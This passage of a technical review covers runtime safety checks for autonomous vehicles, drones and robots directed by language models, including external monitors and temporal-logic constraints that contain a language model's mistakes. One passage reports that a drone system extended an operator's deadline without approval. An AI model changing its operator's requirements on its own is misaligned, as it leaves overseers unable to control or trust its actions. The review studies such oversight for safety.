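The software had enough information to be more cautious. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the collision. She then disappeared from the lidar's view. When a person directly in front of a car disappears at the moment of an impact, that is strong evidence that the person may be underneath. A simple rule could have used this evidence by keeping the car still after an impact unless the sensors could account for everyone who had been nearby.

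Such a rule makes sense because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If designers judge that dragging a person is 100,000 times worse than blocking a lane for ten minutes, pulling over is justified only when the chance that someone is under the car is less than one in 100,000. A collision classifier that is right 99% of the time is not enough on its own to show that the chance is that low.

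In a public statement, Cruise says that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. An account that ended when the car first stopped would have described a crash caused by another driver and omitted the second movement, which engineers most needed to fix. Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%, according to a study of the crash by Koopman (2024), an expert on self-driving vehicle safety. The company later ceased operations.

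### Waymo in San Francisco: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says it worked well in smaller outages.

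A car that had asked for confirmation waited until someone answered. A wait of a few seconds does no harm, but on that day hundreds of cars were meeting dark signals in the same few hours. The sequence below combines the city's records with those that Waymo (2026) submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
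| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about stalled cars than at any other time that day |

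A made-up example shows how quickly a queue like this can grow. Suppose 70 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, cars hardly wait at all. At 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes there are 300 cars in it, each facing a wait of more than two minutes. The queue doesn't shrink until requests fall below 140. (Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for around 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), but has not published how long they take to answer.)

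A company that plans its staffing around normal demand relies on cars running into difficulty at different times, but a power cut creates the same difficulty for every car in the area at once. The stalled cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately. Suspending the service did not solve the problem immediately either, because empty cars returning to the depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

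Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news outlets, including KQED, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, but the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

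*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that the consequences were still serious. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stalled car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

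The cars did well by a narrow definition of safety. Waymo says they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and stopped cars rarely hit anyone. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). That is mostly right, but the software was designed to make a car wait indefinitely for an answer, which made every car dependent on the queue.

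### What Waymo changed, and what happened later in 2026

Waymo made two technical changes, according to its filing. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

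The marked region is in effect a new mode with one safeguard fewer, and like every mode, it has to match actual conditions. If power returns to one street while the region is still marked, or if glare hides a working red light, a car might treat a live signal as a four-way stop with nobody to correct it. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence, but even a record that long with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 2,300 at 95% confidence, and people had confirmed some of those crossings. Even so, the change seems right for a large outage, when waiting does much more harm.

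City officials wanted more than this. During emergencies, they send companies messages asking them to keep their cars out of an area, which is a requested constraint as this report uses the term. During the December power cut, they sent two such messages about one fire, at 17:32 and 17:37. At 17:53, a dispatcher was still on hold trying to have a car moved. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software, but the company would not commit to doing so at the hearing. A ban on entering an area is also not enough for a car already stopped inside it. That car needs a safe way out, for the same reason that the drone needed room to slow down before the building site.

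From July 2026, a state law requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law also provides for geofences around emergency scenes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for emergencies. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often people intervene and where those people work. The office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody is behind the wheel.

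The changes did not end the problem of stalled cars. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. A mode for power cuts might not help with crowds and closed streets. In November, the state ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

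### Choosing between stopping and another fallback

Instead of stopping immediately, a road vehicle can pull over, leave the junction and park, or carry on slowly. Stopping in its lane requires working brakes and some confidence that following traffic will react. Pulling over also requires locating the kerb and checking that the way there is clear and that nobody is touching the car. Moving therefore depends more on perception than staying still does, so it is a poor choice when a possible perception failure triggered the fallback.

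The usual safety condition, that the car must not hit anything, doesn't cover the harm a car can do by blocking a road. Designers could add a time limit for standing in certain places, such as a junction or a fire station's exit, but they would also have to specify what the car does when the limit expires. For example, a car that has waited 30 seconds for an answer at a dark traffic signal could turn right when the way is clear and park in the next street. But after an impact, the car should stay still as long as necessary, because a person may be underneath.

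Where the car stops also matters. On a quiet street, other drivers can easily avoid a stopped car. On a freeway, a driver travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) who takes a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 100 m to stop. A car standing just beyond a bend with 80 m of visibility would therefore be in serious danger. If its sensors still worked, continuing slowly to the shoulder would probably be safer.

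### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance rule

All of these choices come after something has gone wrong. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules meant to stop an automated car from causing a crash in the first place. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance to a vehicle ahead:

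d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- vᵣ is the speed of the following car and v_f the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the following car's response time.
- a is the most it might accelerate before it responds.
- b is the least it will then brake.
- B is the most the car in front might brake.

The rule assumes the worst case within these bounds, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the follower accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes fairly gently. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

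Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s before it responds, then covers another 57.8 m while braking. The car in front stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If the object ahead is stationary, its stopping distance is zero and the safe distance is about 68 m.

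When the gap falls to the safe distance, the follower must brake at b or more. It then cannot hit the car in front as long as both cars stay within the assumed bounds. This rule extends the cart's stopping-distance limit to moving obstacles. The safe distance depends on the chosen values, and rises to 48 m if the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8.

RSS is meant to keep a car from causing a collision, but it cannot prevent every collision that others cause. In the Cruise crash, another driver's car threw the woman in front of the robotaxi, and no reasonable following distance would have helped. A distance rule also does not prevent needless stops, because a car stopped at a dark traffic signal is a safe distance from everything ahead of it.

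### A distance rule can only use what the car perceives

A more basic objection is that the rule needs a correct list of objects and their positions and speeds. In Tempe, with the values above, the rule would have required the SUV to brake for a stationary object in its lane about 68 m before the point of impact, which it reached about 3.6 seconds before it hit the woman. Even gentle braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

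But at that moment, the software was alternately classifying her as a vehicle in the next lane and as a stationary object outside the SUV's path. It did not place her even partly in the SUV's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. Even a carefully proved distance rule would have detected no violation for the first two seconds in which braking mattered if it relied on this software.

One response is to monitor perception itself. In a design called Perception Simplex, a second, simpler obstacle detector checks the neural network's perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this design works and proposes an improved version. The simpler detector has no learned component. It groups lidar measurements by their geometry to determine whether an obstacle exists, without classifying it.

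Its designers derived a condition under which it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

y ≥ kx + b

Here k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm (b is unrelated to braking). With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, for example, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 1 m high up to 80 m away, and one 0.5 m high up to 30 m away. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 80 m from 28 m/s, but to stop within 30 m for the lower obstacle, it must stay below 16 m/s.

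If the network misses an obstacle that the simple detector finds, the safety layer overrides the network and brings the car to a full stop. This protects the car, but it can cause many needless stops because the detector doesn't identify which lane an obstacle is in.

### How Synergistic Simplex reduces needless stops

Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer and the network exchange information. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limit that the action would break, and the network makes a new proposal. The safety layer stops the car only if the second proposal is also unsafe. It also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are to choose how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and does not respond to those further away.

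Safety standards normally forbid a trusted monitor from relying on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is acceptable if the information the monitor borrows is independent of the function it supervises. Their monitor supervises obstacle detection and borrows lane information, so if only obstacle detection fails, the lane information is still correct and the guarantee holds. They prohibit the monitor from using any earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

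If lane and obstacle detection fail together, neither Perception Simplex nor the newer Synergistic Simplex guarantees safety, and the newer design is somewhat worse. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.5, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.8 when nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. The chance of an unsafe action is then 50% with Perception Simplex, 70% with Synergistic Simplex and 90% with the network alone.

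The team tested the designs in a driving simulator, with a neural network that had been made to ignore a stationary obstacle. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
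| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, and the lane information eliminated most of the needless stops. However, neither design completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because the simulation ended whenever emergency braking stopped the car. The network in these tests could not accept limits from the safety layer, so the team used different planning software to test the request for a new proposal. With that software, the car changed lanes early enough to finish 29 of 39 runs. The planner therefore needs enough time to find an alternative to stopping.

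The tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. The proof assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it is useful on a divided highway but doesn't cover a person crossing the road. The independence of lane detection is also debatable. Neither output feeds the other, but one network produces both from the same sensors, so glare or an unusual road layout could make both wrong at once. Construction zones, for example, often have confusing lane markings and objects in unexpected places.

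In Tempe, the simple detector would have avoided the constant reclassification, since it only needed to detect that something was there. Uber's lidar had detected the woman five seconds before impact. Perception Simplex might well have stopped for her while she was still in the next lane, because it treats everything in view as a possible obstacle. Synergistic Simplex would probably have done no more than release the throttle until she entered the SUV's lane. The lane information that prevents needless stops for parked cars would have delayed a necessary stop, unless the safety layer could also tell that she was moving towards the SUV's path.

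## Robots directed by language models and constraints stated in plain words

The checks described so far mostly concern physical quantities such as distance, speed and temperature. When a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, chooses a robot's goals or plans, a command can stay within every physical limit and still be a poor decision. For example, a rescue drone might fly at a safe height, well clear of the trees, but waste battery and daylight searching a lake that the missing person could not have reached. A geofence would not prevent this.

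### CAIRN: a language model that interprets clues

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a system for groups of small drones that search for lost people. Ordinary vision software recognises only the types of object it was trained on, and nobody could list in advance what every discarded object means for every search. A backpack at the start of a trail suggests searching the trail if the missing person is a hiker who carried one, but is much weaker evidence for this if the person is a small child. CAIRN therefore uses a language model, GPT-4o, to assess whether a clue is relevant and suggest where to search next.

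The model's answers can be inconsistent. The researchers showed it a damaged blue and black bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist rode a red one. It classified the bicycle as relevant despite the colour in one query and as irrelevant in another.

CAIRN limits the effect of such errors with a separate statistical model, which assigns a probability to each of five search strategies. It starts from the terrain, the weather and what is known about how people of that age and fitness behave when lost. A clue multiplies the probability of the strategy it supports by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the clue, and the software then rescales all five to add up to 100%. In the researchers' example, a red hat floating in a lake has a strength of 0.8. If one strategy is dominant beforehand, the hat has this effect:

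| Strategy | Before the hat | After the hat |
|---|---|---|
| Search the region around the last known position | 65% | 59% |
| Search waterways | 12% | 20% |
| Search trails | 10% | 9% |
| Search shelters | 8% | 7% |
| Follow the contours of the land | 5% | 5% |

When one strategy is clearly the most likely, a drone may act on a clue by itself only to continue that strategy or switch to it. Here it would need an operator's permission to start searching the lake. When several strategies are about equally likely, the drone may switch between them but must notify the operator.

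CAIRN also weighs the drawbacks of an action against its likely benefit, so a drone can make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without asking. Three language models, called "advocates", use reference material on safety, ethics and aviation rules to look for objections to each plan. If they can't agree, an operator decides. A safety envelope sets hard limits on height, range, battery reserve and permitted airspace, whatever the language model recommends.

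The researchers demonstrated CAIRN in a simulated search in which seven drones looked for a small girl. The drones found a doll, inspected and dismissed a red object in a tree, and then found a hat. An operator approved the switch to a water search, and a drone found the girl on the shore. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but the researchers had placed the relevant clues along a plausible route, and they report no success rate over many searches. They also set many of the probabilities by hand. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take about three minutes, which may be acceptable for interpreting clues but is far too slow for avoiding obstacles.

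A weakness of the design is that the statistical model isn't fully independent of the language model. With the researchers' settings, three quarters of a clue's strength comes from the language model's ratings of relevance and confidence. If the language model made three confident mistakes in a row, each as strong as the hat clue, the statistical model would rate the waterways strategy as the most likely unless an operator rejected the clues.

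### Cognition Envelopes

Much the same team later developed the idea further in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a Cognition Envelope as a layer that holds back a model's decision until an external check finds it acceptable, given the evidence, the uncertainty and the cost. While a safety envelope keeps the drone's position and motion within physical limits, a Cognition Envelope stops plans that are physically safe but contradict the evidence, waste scarce drones or pursue an unsupported goal.

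Their example again uses GPT-4o to interpret clues and propose areas to search. The envelope contains no language model, and checks each proposal as follows:

1. It estimates how quickly the missing person could have reached each patch of ground on foot, given the slope, water, the weather and the person's age and fitness.
2. It estimates how strongly nearby trails, roads, shorelines and other features would attract such a person.
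3. It multiplies the two results to score each patch, and adjusts for size when it combines patches into search areas, so that a large area doesn't score highly just because it is large.
4. It compares the proposed area with the others by its rank, from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top), and by the ratio of its score to the top score.
5. It accepts the proposal if both numbers reach their thresholds. If at least one reaches a lower threshold, it alerts an operator. Otherwise, it rejects the proposal.

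A second check limits the time and battery power that a search may use.

Rank alone could mislead, because the second-best area might have a tiny fraction of the best one's score. The thresholds also depend on how certain the scores are. They are strict when a few areas stand out and looser when all the areas look alike. Suppose acceptance requires a rank of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.6 when the scores are certain, falling to 0.7 and 0.3 when they are very uncertain. The thresholds for an alert fall from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.2. Three proposals would then fare like this:

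| Proposed area | Rank | Ratio to the top score | If certain | If very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 0.95 | 0.80 | Accept | Accept |
| Lakeshore | 0.80 | 0.35 | Alert | Accept |
| Distant ridge | 0.60 | 0.10 | Reject | Alert |

Uncertainty therefore makes this check more permissive. That is reasonable in a search, because when no area stands out, a middling one may be as good as any. Loosening a physical limit in the same way would be dangerous, since a drone should keep further from obstacles when its position is uncertain. This is a good practical reason to keep the two envelopes separate.

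### What the evaluation found

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues created 350 tests from ten imagined searches, half of them adapted from news reports, by varying the clue, the weather, the state of the drones and the time since the last sighting. GPT-4o recognised 47 of 50 relevant clues and dismissed all ten irrelevant ones. Its misses included a clue partly hidden by a passing bird and smoke from a campfire. The researchers concluded that the external check is more useful for the plans than for the clues.

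They then looked at what the envelope did with the plans:

| Where the clue was | Accepted | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| In a remote place, more likely outside it | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures come from a version that scored the areas without using the clue. When the envelope used the clue, it accepted more plans in both groups.

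The check responds to distance, time and barriers such as rivers, but the researchers don't report how many of the rejected plans were bad. If a drone finds the missing girl's mittens in a remote place, searching nearby is probably right, even if a model of walking speeds classifies the place as unreachable. Some of the 44% may have been false alarms of this kind. The envelope can avoid them by taking the clue into account, but it does this only if the language model has rated the clue at least moderately relevant. If the language model misidentifies a stranger's glove as the girl's mitten, the error affects both the plan and the check. A more informative test would insert known bad plans and count how many the envelope stops and how many good plans it delays.

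### Can a language model review its own plan?

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues argue that it is not enough to have the language model criticise its own plan before the drone carries it out, although this would be simpler. The review comes from the same process as the plan and can have the same blind spots. For example, a model that wrongly assumes a river is shallow enough to wade across may carefully check the route, battery and weather when it reviews the plan, yet still rely on that assumption. A check against an external map of water depths would not depend on it.

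The argument is plausible, and the researchers cite studies in which models remained overconfident after reviewing their own reasoning. But they did not compare their envelope with self-review, and they present the claim that self-review is worse as a hypothesis. In their own results, the stages that judged the clues already included self-review and did well, so it may be adequate for some tasks. A second language model is only a partial solution if it learned from similar text. This limitation also applies to CAIRN's advocates, although their separate reference material should help.

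An external check can also miss things. The walking-speed model, for example, would be wrong about a child who had accepted a lift in a car. A check helps when its mistakes differ from the planner's, so designers need to know which evidence the two share.

### From a sentence to a formula

A search area can be more or less plausible, but many of the constraints people want are absolute. If a homeowner tells a robot "never enter the kitchen while the stove is on", software can translate the sentence into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. LTL starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It combines them with the usual logical symbols, ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then), and with symbols for time:

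- □ means "at every step from now on".
- ◇ means "at some step, now or later".
- ○ means "at the next step".
- U means "until".

One translation of the homeowner's sentence is:

□ ¬(kitchen ∧ stove on)

That is, at every step, it must not be true that the robot is in the kitchen and the stove is on. But this forbids *being* in the kitchen, whereas the homeowner said "enter". A more literal translation is:

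□ ((stove on ∧ ¬kitchen) → ○ ¬kitchen)

If the stove is on and the robot is outside the kitchen, it must still be outside at the next step. A monitor can check either formula before each action by working out what the action would change. The two agree until the last row:

| Situation | Proposed action | "Never be in the kitchen" | "Never enter the kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, stove on | Go to the dining room | Allow | Allow |
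| In the dining room, stove on | Go to the kitchen | Block | Block |
| In the dining room, someone has turned the stove off | Go to the kitchen | Allow | Allow |
| In the kitchen, stove off | Turn the stove on | Block | Allow |

Some constraints depend on earlier steps. For "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge", the monitor has to track whether the fish is in the fridge yet. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, and follows the arrows as the robot acts. In the first state, the robot may not pick up the pie. Once the fish is in the fridge, the automaton moves to a second state, where the robot may pick it up.

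Other constraints require the robot to do something. For example, if it must visit the television after putting a book on the shelf, the monitor lets it shelve the book but prevents it from finishing the task until it has visited the television.

### Plug in the Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for enforcing plain-English constraints on robots directed by a language model. A person states the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formulas. A monitor then tests each action the language model proposes and allows it only if all the constraints could still be satisfied afterwards. This resembles requiring a machine to stay in its safe set, but applied to a sequence of tasks instead of a speed or a distance.

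If the monitor blocks an action, GPT-4 writes a short explanation, which the robot's model uses to choose again. In one example, the robot tried to walk to the bathroom, and the explanation was that it had to enter the living room first. When it tried the living room, the next explanation was that it had to enter the bedroom before that. The explanations worked, but each covered only the constraint that the latest action would have broken.

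The automaton blocks forbidden actions, and GPT-4 only words the explanation. A badly worded explanation could confuse the robot or its user, but it could not unblock a forbidden action.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated home with one to five constraints per task. These are the results for tasks that involved handling objects:

| System | Completed the task | Obeyed every constraint |
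|---|---|---|
| Language model that doesn't know the constraints | 94% | 30% |
| Language model with the constraints in its instructions | 100% | 56% |
| The same, with the constraints reworded more precisely by experts | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

More precise wording helped the language model only slightly, so its main difficulty was following the constraints rather than interpreting them. In a simpler task of moving between rooms, the Safety Chip with unchecked translations obeyed the constraints in only 84% of runs and completed 76%, because some translations were wrong.

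The team also used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and gave it up to ten constraints at once. With checked formulas, the robot obeyed every constraint and completed 98% of its tasks. When the constraints were only in the language model's instructions, it never obeyed all of them once there were more than five. In three further tests where the constraints contradicted the task, the system with the Safety Chip stopped safely, while the systems without it attempted the task and broke the constraints.

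GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably follow ten written constraints much better. As with the earlier monitors, the result depends on correct information but not on how good the supervised model is. The simulator gave the monitor the exact location of everything, and the tests on Spot assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. A real robot can't enforce a rule about the stove unless it can detect whether the stove is on.

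### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems translate more accurately and enforce more kinds of constraint. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn drone instructions into signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and deadlines to LTL. On 4,000 test sentences, 98.0% of its formulas matched the correct ones exactly, compared with 45.2% for the same model without this training.

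That leaves about one formula in 50 wrong. If errors were independent, a list of ten constraints would be entirely correct only 82% of the time, so someone still has to check the formulas when a mistake could be dangerous.

Their system plans a route that satisfies the whole formula before the drone takes off. In a real flight, it sent a drone to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones. The drone found a person waiting for rescue, but one flight is not enough to measure the system's reliability.

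Signal temporal logic also gives the margin by which a robot meets or breaks a constraint, called robustness. If a drone must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle and its closest approach is 5 m, the robustness is 3 m. A negative value means the drone broke the constraint. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses this margin for constraints not known during training, such as a region that a user wants the robot to avoid. The controller chooses a learned behaviour that makes progress on the task, then adjusts it to improve the margin. This steers the robot away from the region, but improving the margin on a predicted path does not guarantee that the robot will stay out.

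*RoboSafe* (2025) infers some of its rules from the instruction itself and checks the robot's recent actions against them. Users don't have to state obvious rules, but the inferred ones could be wrong. *LogicGuard* (2025) adds critics based on temporal logic to language-model planners, and has been tried only in simulated environments, including the game Minecraft. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its monitor, AGENT-C, achieved 100% compliance across several benchmarks. Those agents are software, so blocking a step doesn't leave a heavy machine in motion, as it could with a robot.

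### Explaining that a request is impossible

A robot sometimes has to report that no plan can satisfy a request. Kress-Gazit and colleagues worked on this problem before language models could direct robots. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) built a system that lets users instruct a hospital robot assistant in ordinary language. The system generates a controller guaranteed to carry out the task if it is possible, and otherwise explains the problem to the user in plain language.

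A year later, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, showed how to reduce the explanation to the sentences that actually conflict. In one example, the robot receives these instructions:

1. Start in the kitchen.
2. Avoid the west hall.
3. Always keep the camera on.
4. Patrol room 3.

The only way from the kitchen to room 3 is through the west hall, so sentences 1, 2 and 4 conflict. An earlier version of the tool would also have highlighted the camera sentence, which is irrelevant to the conflict, along with every other restriction on the robot's movements.

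The answer is a minimal conflicting set of sentences, so removing any one of them resolves that conflict. Software can find such a set by removing sentences in turn, as with the conflicting limits in the cooling plant. It can also pass the problem to a standard logic solver, which usually took less than a thousandth of a second. The solver has to consider enough moves, though. If it considers only three, it identifies the building's layout as the cause, because the robot couldn't reach room 3 in three moves by any route.

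There can be more than one minimal set of conflicting instructions, and the sets can differ in size. Suppose a robot has to visit an upstairs ward that it can reach only through the west or the east corridor. The user has forbidden both corridors and told the robot to stay on the ground floor. The software might report that the visit conflicts with the two corridor rules. The user then allows the west corridor and learns that the visit also conflicts with the ground-floor rule. The user would be less frustrated if the software looked for further conflicts before asking for a choice.

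A robot can carry out some requests only if people cooperate. It can obey both "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" until the person walks into the kitchen. Raman and Kress-Gazit explain these conflicts with a game in which the user plays the robot and the computer controls everything else. The computer moves the person into the kitchen, and when the user tries to follow, the tool blocks the move and displays the sentence it would violate.

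The stricter translation of the stove rule has the same problem. If the robot is in the kitchen when someone turns on the stove, it has broken the rule without doing anything. It can be sure of obeying only if it never enters the kitchen, but then it can't fetch the plates. The homeowner could solve this by giving the robot ten seconds to leave.

Language models can use such analysis too. In *INPROVF* (2025), a model proposes new skills for a robot whose original plan no longer works. A formal tool checks the skills and reports in plain language which ones would break which safety constraints.

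### Mistranslation and ambiguous requests

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that a formally valid plan can miss the intended meaning of a safety rule if an object isn't available or the rule's trigger condition doesn't match the real situation.

Small words such as "before" cause some of the trouble. "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" might mean that the fish has to go in eventually, or that the robot may leave both where they are. LTL has a separate symbol for each meaning, and Yang and colleagues use both for sentences of this type. Nouns can cause just as much trouble. Their illustration of the pie sentence replaces "fish" with "salmon" and "fridge" with "freezer", terms that the robot's software knows. Those substitutions may be acceptable in some kitchens but not in others.

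Asking the user to approve the formula would not help most people. Yang and colleagues relied on experts to approve it, and suggested a dialogue with untrained users as future work. The robot could look for a situation that one possible translation allows and another forbids, and ask the user about it. For the stove rule, it could ask, "May I turn the stove on while I'm in the kitchen?" The answer would determine which of the two formulas to use.

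A robot that can't ask for clarification can stop when it is unsure. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes GUARDIAN, a monitor for robot arms that users control with brain signals. The software that interprets the signals chose the right action out of four only 27% to 46% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. GUARDIAN halts the arm if the signals are noisy, keep changing or don't clearly favour one action. In tests on recorded signals, it correctly chose whether to halt or proceed in 94% to 97% of trials.

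To do so, it halted in 52% to 71% of them. A user whose robot doesn't act on most requests may well stop using it, so halting can't make up for poor understanding. The main result also needs confirmation, because a separate test with clean signals gave a rate of only 36.5%.

### Who may add, loosen or remove a constraint

Even adding a constraint can make a machine less safe, as gentler braking did for the cart carrying glassware. A new constraint can also conflict with an existing one. Raman and Kress-Gazit give an example in which a robot must stay where it is and radio for help whenever it sees a person, and must keep off the porch unless it is carrying a hazardous item. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the robot can't obey both if a person appears while it is on the porch carrying nothing. Software should therefore test each requested constraint before accepting it, as with the new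 geofences for the neural-network aircraft.

Loosening a constraint requires more care, and whether to allow it should depend on who set the constraint. If a homeowner withdraws the stove rule, the robot returns to the behaviour that its designers approved, so there is little reason to refuse. But the designers may have based a safety proof on a limit on how hard the arm may press against a person, and the homeowner cannot know what else depends on that limit. Users should not be able to loosen such a limit by talking to the robot, however good their reasons sound. The language model that directs the robot should not be able to change any constraint, since the constraints exist partly to contain its mistakes.

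Ping and colleagues built a similar division into their drone system. When a task is impossible, software finds the conflicting requirements, and a language model decides whether to relax a deadline or a condition such as how close the drone must get to its goal. The model isn't given the rules on obstacles and no-fly zones, so it can't relax them. In one simulation, an operator told the drone to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but the detour around an obstacle was too long. With a top speed of 5 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s², a drone that starts at rest can cover at most 87.5 m in that time. The system extended the deadline to 30 seconds without changing the obstacle rule.

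The drone stayed safe, but the system changed the operator's request without the operator's approval. Such a change is harmless if the drone is taking photographs. If it is carrying a defibrillator, the deadline may be the most important safety requirement, and the operator might prefer to send an ambulance. Operators should be able to mark which requirements the system may relax, and should hear about any change before takeoff.

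Sometimes a person needs to set aside a rule that protects others. CAIRN can request an operator's approval to fly into prohibited airspace when someone's life may be at risk. But its safety envelope includes geofences that no autonomous behaviour may cross, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues don't explain how the operator's approval would change them. The approval has no effect if the geofence stays in place, but if approval removes it, the limit depends entirely on the operator's judgement during an urgent search. A compromise would be to open a narrow corridor for a few minutes, with the aviation authority's consent, and keep every other limit in force.

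The same question arises at home, where a robot may hear spoken constraints from a parent, a child, a visitor or the television. A monitor based on temporal logic treats every formula alike, whoever asked for it, so designers would have to add a record of who set each constraint and who may withdraw it. A visitor could then tell the robot to keep out of the guest room but could not cancel a parent's rule about the stove.

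## Experiments on explaining interventions and allowing overrides

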